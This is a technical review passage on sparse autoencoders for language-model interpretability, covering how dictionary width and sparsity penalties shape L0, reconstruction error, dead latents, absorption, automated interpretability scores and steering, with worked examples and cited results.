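Adding latents can raise or lower L0. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can fall, using an example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square needs two active latents. With nine latents, it can have one for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. The L1 penalty also favours the second arrangement, because merging features that occur together lowers the L1 sum. But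 a hundred colours and a hundred shapes would take 10,000 latents to cover every combination, compared with 200 to represent colours and shapes separately, so specific latents are easier to fit into wide dictionaries.

L0 can also rise, because a wider SAE has room for features that a narrower one leaves out. Once a rare feature has its own latent, that latent fires whenever the feature is present.

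Since L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, the two effects are easy to put together. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which the latent for a new feature *i* fires, and $q_j$ the share on which a specific latent *j* replaces two general ones. Then

$$\Delta L_0 = \sum_i p_i - \sum_j q_j$$

A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 adds only 0.001 to L0, so it takes 1,000 of them to offset a reduction of one active latent per token. Whether the additions outweigh the reductions depends on the model and the text, so it has to be measured and can't be derived from the formula.

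Leask and colleagues observed both effects by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, without retraining. They called a latent "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with an SAE half its size. One of them fires on "make sure". On those tokens, the smaller SAE's MSE is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher.

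Adding the novel latents raised L0. Replacing the smaller SAE's other latents with their closest counterparts from the larger one lowered L0 on average. Both steps reduced MSE on average. Leask and colleagues saw the same pattern at each of four doublings in dictionary size, from 768 latents to 12,288.

### A width sweep on GPT-2

The same paper lists eight SAEs that together form a width sweep at fixed λ. All of them reconstruct the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with a coefficient of 0.00008 and 300 million training tokens. The penalty sums over latents instead of averaging, so the coefficient has the same strength at every width. The last column divides the width by L0:

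| Width | L0 | MSE | Loss recovered | Average latent fires once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 22 tokens |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 39 tokens |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 72 tokens |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 140 tokens |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 280 tokens |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 573 tokens |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 1,159 tokens |
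| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 2,239 tokens |

L0 rises by 24% between 768 and 6,144 latents, then stays between 42.4 and 43.9 as the width grows another 16-fold. At first, newly represented features seem to raise L0 more than specific latents lower it, and after that the two effects roughly cancel. Reconstruction improves throughout, with MSE falling by 58% in total.

The plateau may partly reflect the training budget. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-2 small needs to converge grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6. By that rule, an SAE with 128 times as many latents needs about 18 times as many tokens, but all eight SAEs were trained on 300 million. If L0 was still falling in the widest runs when training stopped, L0 in fully trained SAEs would decline with width instead of leveling off. Each width also has only one run, so the small ups and downs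 could be noise.

Results from larger models don't settle the direction either. Templeton and colleagues trained three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs at λ = 5, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, but they reported L0 only as below 300 for each. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live ones. A 32-fold increase in width therefore gave only an 11-fold increase in live latents.

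### How many latents stay alive

Cunningham and colleagues counted live latents across a grid of coefficients and widths, treating a latent as live if it fired more than 10 times in 10 million activations. In the residual stream, with suitable settings, all the latents could be live in dictionaries with at least four times as many latents as the activation has entries. For Pythia-70M, whose residual stream activations have 512 entries, four times is 2,048 latents.

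MLP layers were much worse, with many dead latents even at a coefficient of zero, where the L1 penalty can't be the cause. The paper attributes them to the MLP's nonlinearity, which leaves a large part of the activation space empty, so latents easily get stuck where they hardly ever fire. In one example, a dictionary has twice as many latents as the layer has neurons, but fewer than half of those latents fire often enough for automated interpretation. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices, instead of transposes of each other, reduced the number of dead latents.

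The team used these counts to choose its coefficients, 0.00086 for the residual stream and 0.00032 for MLPs. The counts also show why nominal width can mislead, since a width sweep reveals little about how extra latents affect L0 if most of them die.

### Width and sparsity in one formula

Gao and colleagues' formula for the normalised MSE of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 covers width as well as sparsity. With *J* latents, of which *k* are active on each token, it is

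$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln J - 0.042\ln k\,\ln J} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term doesn't depend on width, so it limits how much extra latents can help. At *k* = 32 the formula gives an error of 0.47 for 32,768 latents, 0.42 for 131,072 and 0.37 for 524,288. A wider SAE can also be sparser at the same error. By the same formula, an SAE with 524,288 latents needs about 18 active latents to match the error of one with 131,072 latents and 32 active.

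TopK fixes L0 in advance, so the formula can't directly predict L0 at a fixed λ, but it does give how much one more active latent reduces the error. At *k* = 32, the normalised MSE falls by about 0.002 at all three widths. If an L1 SAE stops activating latents once the next one would reduce the error too little, its L0 should hardly depend on width, which is roughly what the GPT-2 sweep shows above 6,144 latents. This is only suggestive, because the L1 penalty depends on how strongly latents fire, not on how many do.

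Gao and colleagues argue that comparing MSE across widths is unfair because a wider dictionary is a looser information bottleneck. Specifying which latent is active takes up to 9.6 bits in a dictionary of 768 latents and up to 16.6 bits in one of 98,304. At the same L0, the wider SAE can therefore pass on more information about each token.

The best L0 may depend on dictionary width. In a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average, *Sparse but Wrong* trained SAEs with 25 latents. Their latents matched single features best at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. An L0 of 11 is right for SAEs with 50 latents but would be too high for these.

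### A 30% fall in L0 at almost the same loss

An SAE with half as many latents, trained for twice as long, takes about the same compute, so it is reasonable to compare the two. In Anthropic's comparison of this kind, the narrower SAE had 30% lower L0, while MSE and the L1 sum changed by less than 1%. Judged by L0 and MSE alone, the narrower SAE looks much sparser and reconstructs about as well. Getting the same drop in L0 by raising λ would take an increase of about 29%, based on how fast L0 fell between λ = 5 and λ = 10 on Anthropic's four-layer MLP.

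Anthropic doesn't explain the result, but weak activations could account for it. If 30% of the active latents disappeared, the L1 sum fell by less than 1%, and the other latents didn't change, then the lost latents' average activation was less than one-thirtieth of the overall average. For example, on Anthropic's one-layer model at λ = 5, L0 is 38.7 and the L1 sum is 11.6, so the average activation is 0.30. Twelve latents with activations of 0.01 would make up about 30% of that L0 and about 1% of that L1 sum.

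The training loss hardly distinguishes between a very weak activation and none. In the one-latent case, the best activation is *f* = *a* − λ/2. Compared with leaving the latent off, it lowers the loss by

$$a^2 - \big[(a - f)^2 + \lambda f\big] = f^2$$

A latent with an activation of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0001. If the baseline error is 512, the total loss of the one-layer SAE is about 92, so twelve such latents lower it by about 0.001%. Firing by mistake has a larger but still small effect. At λ = 5, a latent with an activation of 0.01 on a token that doesn't contain its feature adds about 0.05 to the loss, so twelve add 0.6, or less than 1%.

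Either change could have lowered L0. Longer training gives the encoder more time to suppress weak false firings, and a narrower dictionary has fewer latents that could fire by mistake. Two more runs would separate these effects, one that only halves the width and one that only doubles the training length.

Longer training can also change the latents after reconstruction has settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction at the smaller budgets was close to the reference. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, after training on 5 million activations only 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference, and after 50 million only 29% did. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents during training, so these SAEs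 had similar sparsity and reconstruction but mostly different latents.

### Removing the weakest activations

Weak activations can be useful, so setting them to zero to reduce L0 can raise the language model's loss. In an experiment on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, zeroing every activation below a single cutoff halved L0 but raised the loss by about 0.08, an 8% increase in perplexity. Using a separate cutoff for each latent did worse.

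Removing the weak activations raised MSE as well as the language model's loss. If they had only been fitting noise that the model ignores, the loss should not have risen, so they carry some information, although half of the active latents together account for a fairly small part of the model's performance.

The encoder can also inflate L0 by activating more latents than the dictionary needs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic data in which 60 features are active on average. It kept the decoders of trained ReLU SAEs fixed and replaced the encoder with an iterative search for the best latent activations on each sample. In one setting with 3,072 features, the search reduced L0 from 113 to 69.6 and raised explained variance from 0.76 to 0.87.

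L0 fell in 13 of the 16 settings and rose in the other three, once from 56.5 to 99.5. The number of latents the search uses depends on its own sparsity penalty, so 69.6 isn't the "real" L0 of that dictionary either. But the experiment shows that L0 depends on both the encoder and the decoder, and that two SAEs with almost the same decoder can have very different L0 values.

### Other reasons why equal L0 can mislead

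Activations with large norms at the start of a sequence can greatly affect the average L0. For example, if an SAE fires 40 latents on ordinary tokens and 2,000 on the first token of each sequence, its L0 is 71 on sequences of 64 tokens, 55 on sequences of 128 and 42 on sequences of 1,024. If the evaluation leaves out first tokens, its L0 is 40. Gao and colleagues use sequences of 64 tokens, Leask and colleagues use up to 128, and *SAEBench* uses 1,024. Longer sequences also give the language model more context for later tokens, which may activate different features.

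Leask and colleagues train on OpenWebText, *SAEBench* trains on the Pile, and Choi and colleagues use FineWeb for their language models. These datasets contain different mixtures of prose, code and other material, so the same SAE could have a different L0 on each.

Layers differ in how sparse their activations are. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, decomposed the activations of four small BERT models layer by layer. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Activations became less sparse in the middle of the model and then sparser again near the end. An L0 of 40 may therefore be higher than one layer needs and too low for another.

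Even at one site, SAEs with nearly the same L0 can differ widely in how many latents fire often. In 2024 notes on newer kinds of SAE, Anthropic compared a standard SAE with an L0 of 38 and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 37. In the standard SAE, 360 latents fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, compared with 4,998 in the Gated SAE.

Only 13 of the standard SAE's 360 more frequent latents fired on more than 1% of tokens. Even if those 13 fired on every token and the other 347 on 1% of tokens, together they would contribute only 16.5 to L0. The remaining 21.5 must come from at least 21,500 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer. In the Gated SAE, the 4,998 more frequent latents could account for the whole L0.

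A few very dense latents can account for a large part of L0. Ten latents that each fire on half of all tokens add 5 to L0 but give little information about any particular token. In a TopK run with *k* = 100, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most seemed uninterpretable.

Average L0 also doesn't show how much the number of active latents varies between tokens. An SAE that fires 10 latents on half of the tokens and 70 on the other half has the same average L0 as a TopK SAE that always fires 40.

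### Measures that depend less on weak activations

The simplest remedy is to count only activations above a cutoff and report the result alongside the ordinary L0. The reconstruction should use the same cutoff. Otherwise, weak activations still contribute to the reconstruction without being counted, and the SAE looks sparser with no increase in error. Like λ, the cutoff has to scale with the activations.

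Deng and colleagues propose two measures that don't need a cutoff. The first, the average coefficient norm, divides the average L1 sum by the average of the largest latent activation on each token:

$$S_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\sum_i f_i}{\mathbb{E}\,\max_i f_i}$$

If five latents have an activation of 1 and five have 0.02, L0 is 10 but $S_1$ is 5.1. Multiplying all the activations by 10 changes neither number. The two measures agree when all active latents are equally strong, but $S_1$ can greatly undercount the active latents when one dominates. For example, activations of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give $S_1$ = 2, although five latents are clearly active.

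The second measure, the normalised loss, divides the whole training loss by λ times the same average maximum. This equals $S_1$ plus a term for the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{norm} = S_1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\max_i f_i}$$

The extra term stops an SAE from looking very sparse just because it reconstructs almost nothing. But the formula contains λ, so multiplying the activations by *c* leaves the normalised loss unchanged only if λ is also multiplied by *c*.

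Deng and colleagues tested these measures on synthetic data with a known average number of active features, using an iterative sparse-coding method instead of an SAE encoder. The ordinary count of non-zero activations was too high. The two new measures were close to the true number when their values were below 20, but levelled off above that, so they are more useful for comparing fairly sparse SAEs than for judging one with hundreds of active features per token. In Anthropic's case of the 30% drop, $S_1$ would have barely changed if the strongest activation on each token stayed about the same.

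### Matching runs before comparing them

No single measure can replace whole curves of MSE against L0, which let researchers compare MSE at the same L0 or L0 at the same MSE.

At the dense end of the curve, comparing MSE at a fixed L0 is safer than comparing L0 at a fixed MSE, because a small error in MSE produces a large error in the matched L0. On Anthropic's four-layer MLP, a difference of 0.001 in normalised MSE corresponds to a difference of 3.4 in L0 between λ = 2 and λ = 5, but only 0.7 between λ = 5 and λ = 10.

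Some papers use the runs closest to a target L0 without interpolating. Leask and colleagues criticise the original evaluation of JumpReLU SAEs for doing this, because the SAEs it compared differed significantly in sparsity. Choi and colleagues accept any run within 15% of the target, so for a target of 64, one SAE could have an L0 of 55 and another 73. Among the acceptable runs, they choose the one that does best on a combination of consistency between seeds and the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicates. Choosing runs this way is reasonable for finding each method's best result, but the remaining gap in L0 could affect a close comparison, including one of interpretability.

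*SynthSAEBench* (2026) gets closer by adjusting the coefficient automatically during training until L0 reaches its target. It does this for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. This avoids searching over λ but matches only the average number of active latents, so the SAEs can still differ in the weak activations and skewed firing rates described above.

### A minimum reporting list

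A reader who wants to compare an SAE with one from another paper needs at least the following:

- The language model, layer and site, together with the average activation length before and after normalisation.
- The loss as the code computes it, including which terms it sums and which it averages, and the final value of λ.
- The dictionary width, the number of live latents and the definition of "dead".
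- The number of training tokens and steps, and whether L0 was still changing at the end.
- The evaluation dataset, the sequence length and any token positions left out.
- The average L0, the cutoff for counting a latent as active, and the median and 90th percentile across tokens.
- L0 at one higher cutoff, with MSE and spliced loss recalculated at that cutoff.
- How many latents fire on more than 1% and more than 10% of tokens, and how much of L0 they account for.
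- The L1 sum, the normalised MSE with its baseline, the spliced loss and the unmodified model's loss on the same tokens.
- The same numbers for the neighbouring coefficients in the sweep, and for at least one repeated run with a different seed.

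## How sparsity affects the interpretability of latents

Researchers usually measure how interpretable an SAE's latents are by having a language model describe them and then testing the descriptions. Sparser SAEs tend to score higher on this test, but some other measures, including how much of a concept a single latent covers, can get worse when very few latents fire.

### Describing latents and testing the descriptions

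*SAEBench* uses GPT-4o mini to score 1,000 live latents per SAE. The model first receives passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what activates it. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new, unmarked passages activate the latent. The automated interpretability score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

Two of the 14 passages contain some of the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample that favours stronger activations, and ten are random. If the latent doesn't activate on any of the random passages, a judge that always answers "none" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71%, so a score of 80% is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline.

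Braun and colleagues use a different test. GPT-4 Turbo describes a latent from five of the passages that activate it most, and GPT-3.5 Turbo uses the description to predict the latent's activations on 20 other top-activating passages. Because the test includes no random passages, it covers only the latent's strong activations, and its scores aren't comparable with those from *SAEBench*.

Language models seem to be reasonable substitutes for human judges. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, give the judge no description of the latent and show five passages, four that activate it and one that doesn't. On 56 latents from TopK SAEs, people picked the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

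### Why rarely firing latents have an advantage

The average latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the dictionary width. With 16,384 latents, that is 0.3% of tokens at an L0 of 50 and 5% at an L0 of 820. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the test on 90 SAEs and describe each passage as a window of 21 tokens. If the average latent fired independently on each token, it would fire at least once in about 6% of random windows at an L0 of 50 and 66% at an L0 of 820.

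Suppose a judge recognises all four chosen passages but predicts that the latent is silent on every random one. Its expected score depends only on how often the latent fires:

| Dictionary width | Score at L0 = 50 | Score at L0 = 820 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 84% | 29% |
| 16,384 | 96% | 53% |
| 65,536 | 99% | 83% |

The effect should be smaller in practice, because a real judge with a good description would also predict many of the random firings, and because firings tend to cluster. Firing rates also vary widely within an SAE. But the bias favours both low L0 and wide dictionaries, even when the descriptions are equally good.

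Activations in random passages may also be harder to predict because many are weak. Paulo and Belrose found accuracy up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of a latent's activations than for the weakest tenth, although accuracy was well above chance even for the weakest. In the *SAEBench* test, nearly all of a rare latent's activations come from the four chosen passages, which favour strong activations, while most of a frequent latent's activations come from random passages and have ordinary strength.

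### Scores for SAEs with an L1 penalty

In *SAEBench*, a lower L0 often improves the automated interpretability score across ReLU SAEs trained with the standard L1 penalty and six newer kinds of SAE. The benchmark covers L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Its ReLU SAEs come in three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and reconstruct the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M.

Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for ReLU SAEs, with the score highest at low L0 and gradually falling as more latents fire. Their SAEs all have 16,384 latents, so width can't explain it. For the ReLU SAEs, they used six L1 coefficients from 0.012 to 0.06 to cover L0 values from about 820 down to 50, so a fivefold increase in the coefficient cut L0 about 16-fold.

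The experiment by Braun and colleagues on GPT-2 small separates the effect of L0 from that of the training objective. Every SAE in it has an L1 penalty, and the end-to-end ones are the version that also has to match the model's later activations. In the table, a positive difference means that the end-to-end SAE scored higher:

| Layer | Matched on | L0, end-to-end | L0, ordinary | Difference in score |
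|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 17.9 | 18.4 | −0.01 |
| 6 | L0 | 36.8 | 42.8 | −0.01 |
| 10 | L0 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Loss increase | 36.2 | 73.5 | 0.08 |
| 6 | Loss increase | 36.8 | 69.4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | Loss increase | 70.2 | 162.7 | 0.02 |

At similar L0, the objective made no detectable difference to interpretability scores. The 95% intervals extend about 0.06 either side, so a small effect is possible. Among SAEs that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts, the ordinary ones needed 1.9 to 2.3 times as many active latents and scored clearly lower at layers 2 and 6.

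Both layer 6 comparisons use the same end-to-end SAE, so subtracting one difference from the other compares the two ordinary SAEs. Raising λ from 4 to 6 lowered L0 from 69.4 to 42.8 and raised the score by about 0.11. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.19. The random-passage bias can't explain this gain, because this test has no random passages. At layer 10, the same subtraction gives almost no change in score (−0.01) when λ rises from 6 to 10 and L0 falls from 162.7 to 74.9. So a higher L1 coefficient can make latents easier to describe, but doesn't always.

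### Scores for other kinds of SAE

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* compares TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at *k* = 32 and *k* = 128, all with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. For both kinds, the less sparse SAEs tend to be less interpretable by the *SAEBench* score. The width and the model stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of L0 fairly well.

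The paper's own SAE scores almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32. Its training loss averages the reconstruction error over every number of latents from 1 to 128, using the strongest ones first, so each latent has to be useful when only a few others are available. Latents can therefore be easy to describe even at a high L0 if training also rewards reconstructions that use only a few of them. However, this SAE's latents tend to fire less often, so the bias towards rare latents may account for some of its advantage.

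*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without a language-model judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of short stories that describe the same subject in opposite ways, such as a very powerful computer and a useless one. For each pair, it finds the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories. It adds the largest deviation from the average over all subjects, then subtracts 0.25 times the SAE's "sparsity".

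The paper doesn't define sparsity, but its formula for the score subtracts it, so it is probably L0 or the share of latents that fire. Across 36 SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, those with higher sparsity values tend to have lower scores. The unclear definition doesn't matter much here, because both measures rank SAEs of the same width identically. The larger problem is that subtracting sparsity builds part of the negative relationship into the score.

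A comparison with scores from *SAEBench* is more informative. Without the sparsity term, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 across 48 SAEs, and subtracting the term raised it to 0.71. Sparsity therefore helps predict how well a language model can describe an SAE's latents. Gulko and colleagues chose the factor of 0.25 to maximise agreement on these SAEs, so 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

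### Wider dictionaries

Width also affects interpretability. *SAEBench* averages results over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 and compares widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Automated interpretability and loss recovered generally rise with width for every kind of SAE. All the SAEs train on 500 million tokens, so the wider ones use more compute but no more data.

Some of the rise in interpretability may be an artifact of the test. At a fixed L0, quadrupling the width cuts the average firing rate to a quarter. At an L0 of 50, this raised the hypothetical judge's score from 84% to 96%. Wider dictionaries also have room for more specific latents, which may be easier to describe. The published averages don't separate these two explanations.

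Gulko and colleagues also find that wider SAEs score higher, in a study of 15 JumpReLU SAEs. But their widest SAEs have the lowest sparsity values, and therefore the smallest penalties. If sparsity means the share of latents that fire, it automatically falls as width increases at a fixed L0.

### Measures that favour a higher L0

Besides automated interpretability, *SAEBench* tests whether latents detect known concepts and keep different concepts apart. The best L0 differs between measures:

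| Measure | What it tests | L0 that tends to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts where a latent fires | Low |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can detect a labelled concept | Often moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier relying on an irrelevant concept | Often moderate |
| Absorption | Whether the main latents for a concept fire wherever it occurs | High |
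| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone | High, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | High, above 400 |
| Loss recovered | Whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions | High |

The RAVEL test replaces the values of the SAE's latents for "Paris" with values from "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. *SAEBench* suggests that very sparse SAEs may do worse on such tests because they have to combine several concepts in fewer active latents. For example, if a single latent represents blue squares, it can't be used to change only the colour.

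Sparse probing covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying someone's profession from a biography or the language of a document. For each task, it selects the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. Very low L0 can lower probing accuracy if the latent for the concept is missing or covers only some cases. *Sparse but Wrong* also reports that probing accuracy peaks at intermediate L0 values in its sweeps.

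The ReLU SAEs are an exception to the pattern that moderate sparsity works best. They do worse than the other kinds on most measures, but those with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 have the best single-latent probing results of all. This may be because the test averages activations over up to 128 tokens, so many weak activations can add up to a useful signal. However, the differences are small, and *SAEBench* finds that probing separates architectures and sparsity levels poorly.

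### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption happens when a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover. Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". The snake feature never occurs without the S feature. Their directions are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 3 when present, so the activation is (3, 0) for "sand" and (3, 3) for "snake".

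One SAE has a latent for each feature, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another keeps the S latent but gives the snake latent the direction (0.71, 0.71), which points along the whole activation for "snake". With λ = 1, the best latent activations on "snake" are:

| SAE | S latent | Snake latent | L0 | L1 sum | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
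| With absorption | 0 | 3.74 | 1 | 3.74 | 0.25 | 3.99 |

Both SAEs represent "sand" identically, with an activation of 2.5 on the S latent. On "snake", absorption lowers L0, the L1 sum and the error. An SAE with absorption can therefore score better on every metric in a sweep, even though its S latent no longer fires on every word that starts with S.

An ordinary encoder can learn this. If the S latent has encoder weights (1, −1) and a bias of −0.5, its input is 2.5 on "sand" and −0.5 on "snake", and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. The negative weight on the snake feature switches off the S latent when that feature is active.

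A single latent can represent "snake" and "starts with S" together because the first implies the second. If "snake" could also occur without "starts with S", the merged latent would represent those cases badly, and the SAE would need another latent for them. The same one-way relationship holds between "pig" and "mammal", and between "red" and "colour".

Absorption lowers the loss on "snake" by 1.51 at λ = 1, but by only 0.34 at λ = 0.2. Anything that makes the merged latent less accurate, such as feature strengths that vary from token to token, offsets the smaller gain more easily. TopK sparsity can also cause absorption, because absorption frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

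Absorption can also be partial. If the S feature has a strength of 4 on one occurrence of "snake" and the snake feature still has a strength of 3, the snake latent covers 3 of the 4 and the S latent fires at 1, ignoring shrinkage. The absorption score in *SAEBench*, which builds on a test by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), counts partial absorption. A linear classifier is used to find the direction for each first letter, and the score measures how much of that direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. The score is 0.75 in the "snake" example and 1 for full absorption. If absorption is full on one S-word in 20 and absent on the rest, the average score is 0.05.

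On this test, a higher L0 reduces absorption. Absorption increases with dictionary width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes at once. A wider dictionary has more room for latents like the one for "snake", so a large width can cause absorption, as a low L0 can.

ReLU SAEs do worst on the absorption test, but shrinkage may explain part of this. The test counts absorption only when the main latents supply less than the full strength of the letter feature, which happens more often when an SAE underestimates activations. Any other active latent that points slightly towards the letter's direction then raises the absorption score.

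Wang and colleagues describe the opposite trend. In their SAEs, absorption is low when few latents fire and rises with L0. They use the same test and include the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their SAEs have about 16,000 latents instead of the 65,000 in the main *SAEBench* results, but *SAEBench* reports similar trends at smaller widths. The snake example supports the *SAEBench* finding that sparsity encourages absorption, but it doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ.

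### Easy to describe but incomplete

A latent can be easy to describe and still fail to fire on many instances of its concept. Anthropic gives the example of a latent that seems to represent flowers but fires on a description of one kind of flower and not another.

Suppose such a latent fires on half of all passages about flowers and nowhere else, and its description is "flowers". In the *SAEBench* test, the four chosen passages all activate the latent and are about flowers, so the judge gets them right. If 1% of random passages are about flowers, the ten random ones include an average of 0.1 such passages, and the latent doesn't fire on half of these. The judge therefore makes an average of 0.05 mistakes in 14 predictions and scores 99.6%. In a probing task where half of the texts are about flowers, the same latent would detect only half of the flower texts, for an accuracy of 75%.

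A lower L0 can raise automated interpretability while making absorption worse. When more specific latents fire in place of a general one, the general latent fires less often, but the cases where it still fires may fit a simple description. The cases it misses are rare in random passages but common in a test built around the concept.

Anthropic designed its contrastive test to catch this problem. Claude writes pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The test uses latents that fire on only one sentence in a pair. A language model gets examples of text that activates the latent and has to predict which of the two sentences activates it. If a flower latent fires on a sentence about a rose but not on one about a tulip, its apparent meaning fits both sentences, so the model has to guess.

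In a sweep over sparsity coefficients using SAEs with about 260,000 latents, newer kinds of SAE did better than standard ReLU SAEs with the same MSE on this and similar tests. Anthropic describes this work as preliminary. It chose the tests partly because their scores improved when more latents or longer training lowered the loss. Choosing tests this way assumes that a lower loss means better latents, but absorption also lowers the loss in the snake example.

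### Interpretability and steering

Some researchers want to use latents to steer a model, which means changing what it does by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations while it generates text. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They used 90 SAEs of the same width, covering three language models, five SAE architectures and six levels of L0.

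For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the intended concept, was relevant to the instruction, and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Average scores for the three models were only between 0.13 and 0.17.

Across all 90 SAEs, interpretability and steering had a rank correlation of 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

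| L0 | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the result at an L0 of 50 is statistically clear. Each row contains 15 SAEs, one for each combination of architecture and language model, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between models or architectures. Within the three language models taken separately, the correlations were 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, so differences between models can't explain all of the overall correlation.

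For the 18 ReLU SAEs, the correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.04). These SAEs differ in both L0 and language model. The result is consistent with a lower L0 improving both interpretability and steering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

The choice of latents strongly affected steering. Wang and colleagues amplified one latent at a time and selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and roughly doubled it on the other two models.

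They also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection, with a rank correlation of −0.07. But this figure compares interpretability with the percentage *gain* from selection, not with the steering score afterwards. An SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100% but is still better for steering. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best.

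## Whether the coefficient has a correct value

Most papers treat sparsity as a free choice about how much detail to use in describing each activation. On this view, a smaller λ gives a more detailed description, and no level of detail is wrong. The other view is that a language model represents a definite number of features on each token, and an SAE with too many or too few active latents will learn the wrong directions. If so, λ has a correct value, or at least a correct range.

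Researchers can test the second view directly only on synthetic data, where they choose the features. They then know the *true L0*, the average number of features active per sample, and can check which directions an SAE has recovered.

### An early grid over λ and width

One of the first such tests, in 2022, varied the L1 coefficient and the dictionary width together. The researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built each sample from about five of them, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. To score an SAE, they took each true direction $F_g$, found the most similar decoder direction $d_j$, and averaged the similarities over all *G* true directions:

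$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, F_g)$$

A score of 1 means that the SAE has learned every true direction. Duplicate or spurious latents don't lower the score.

With 512 latents, the SAEs recovered the true directions at coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 and did worse outside this range. Their loss averaged the error over entries and the penalty over latents, so the range corresponds to λ between 0.015 and 0.15 in the summed loss. The one-latent threshold of λ/2 is then between 0.0075 and 0.075, so a latent would miss only the weakest 1–8% of its feature's occurrences. Below the range, SAEs could still reconstruct well while learning poor directions.

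Dictionaries up to eight times as wide also recovered almost all the features, but they needed larger coefficients. This is at least partly because the penalty is averaged over latents, so the same coefficient has less effect in a wider dictionary.

The synthetic runs also suggested three ways to find the right settings without knowing the features. Latents started to die when the coefficient or the width was too large. Reconstruction error and the L1 sum barely changed across the good range of coefficients. SAEs of different widths learned similar directions when the settings were right.

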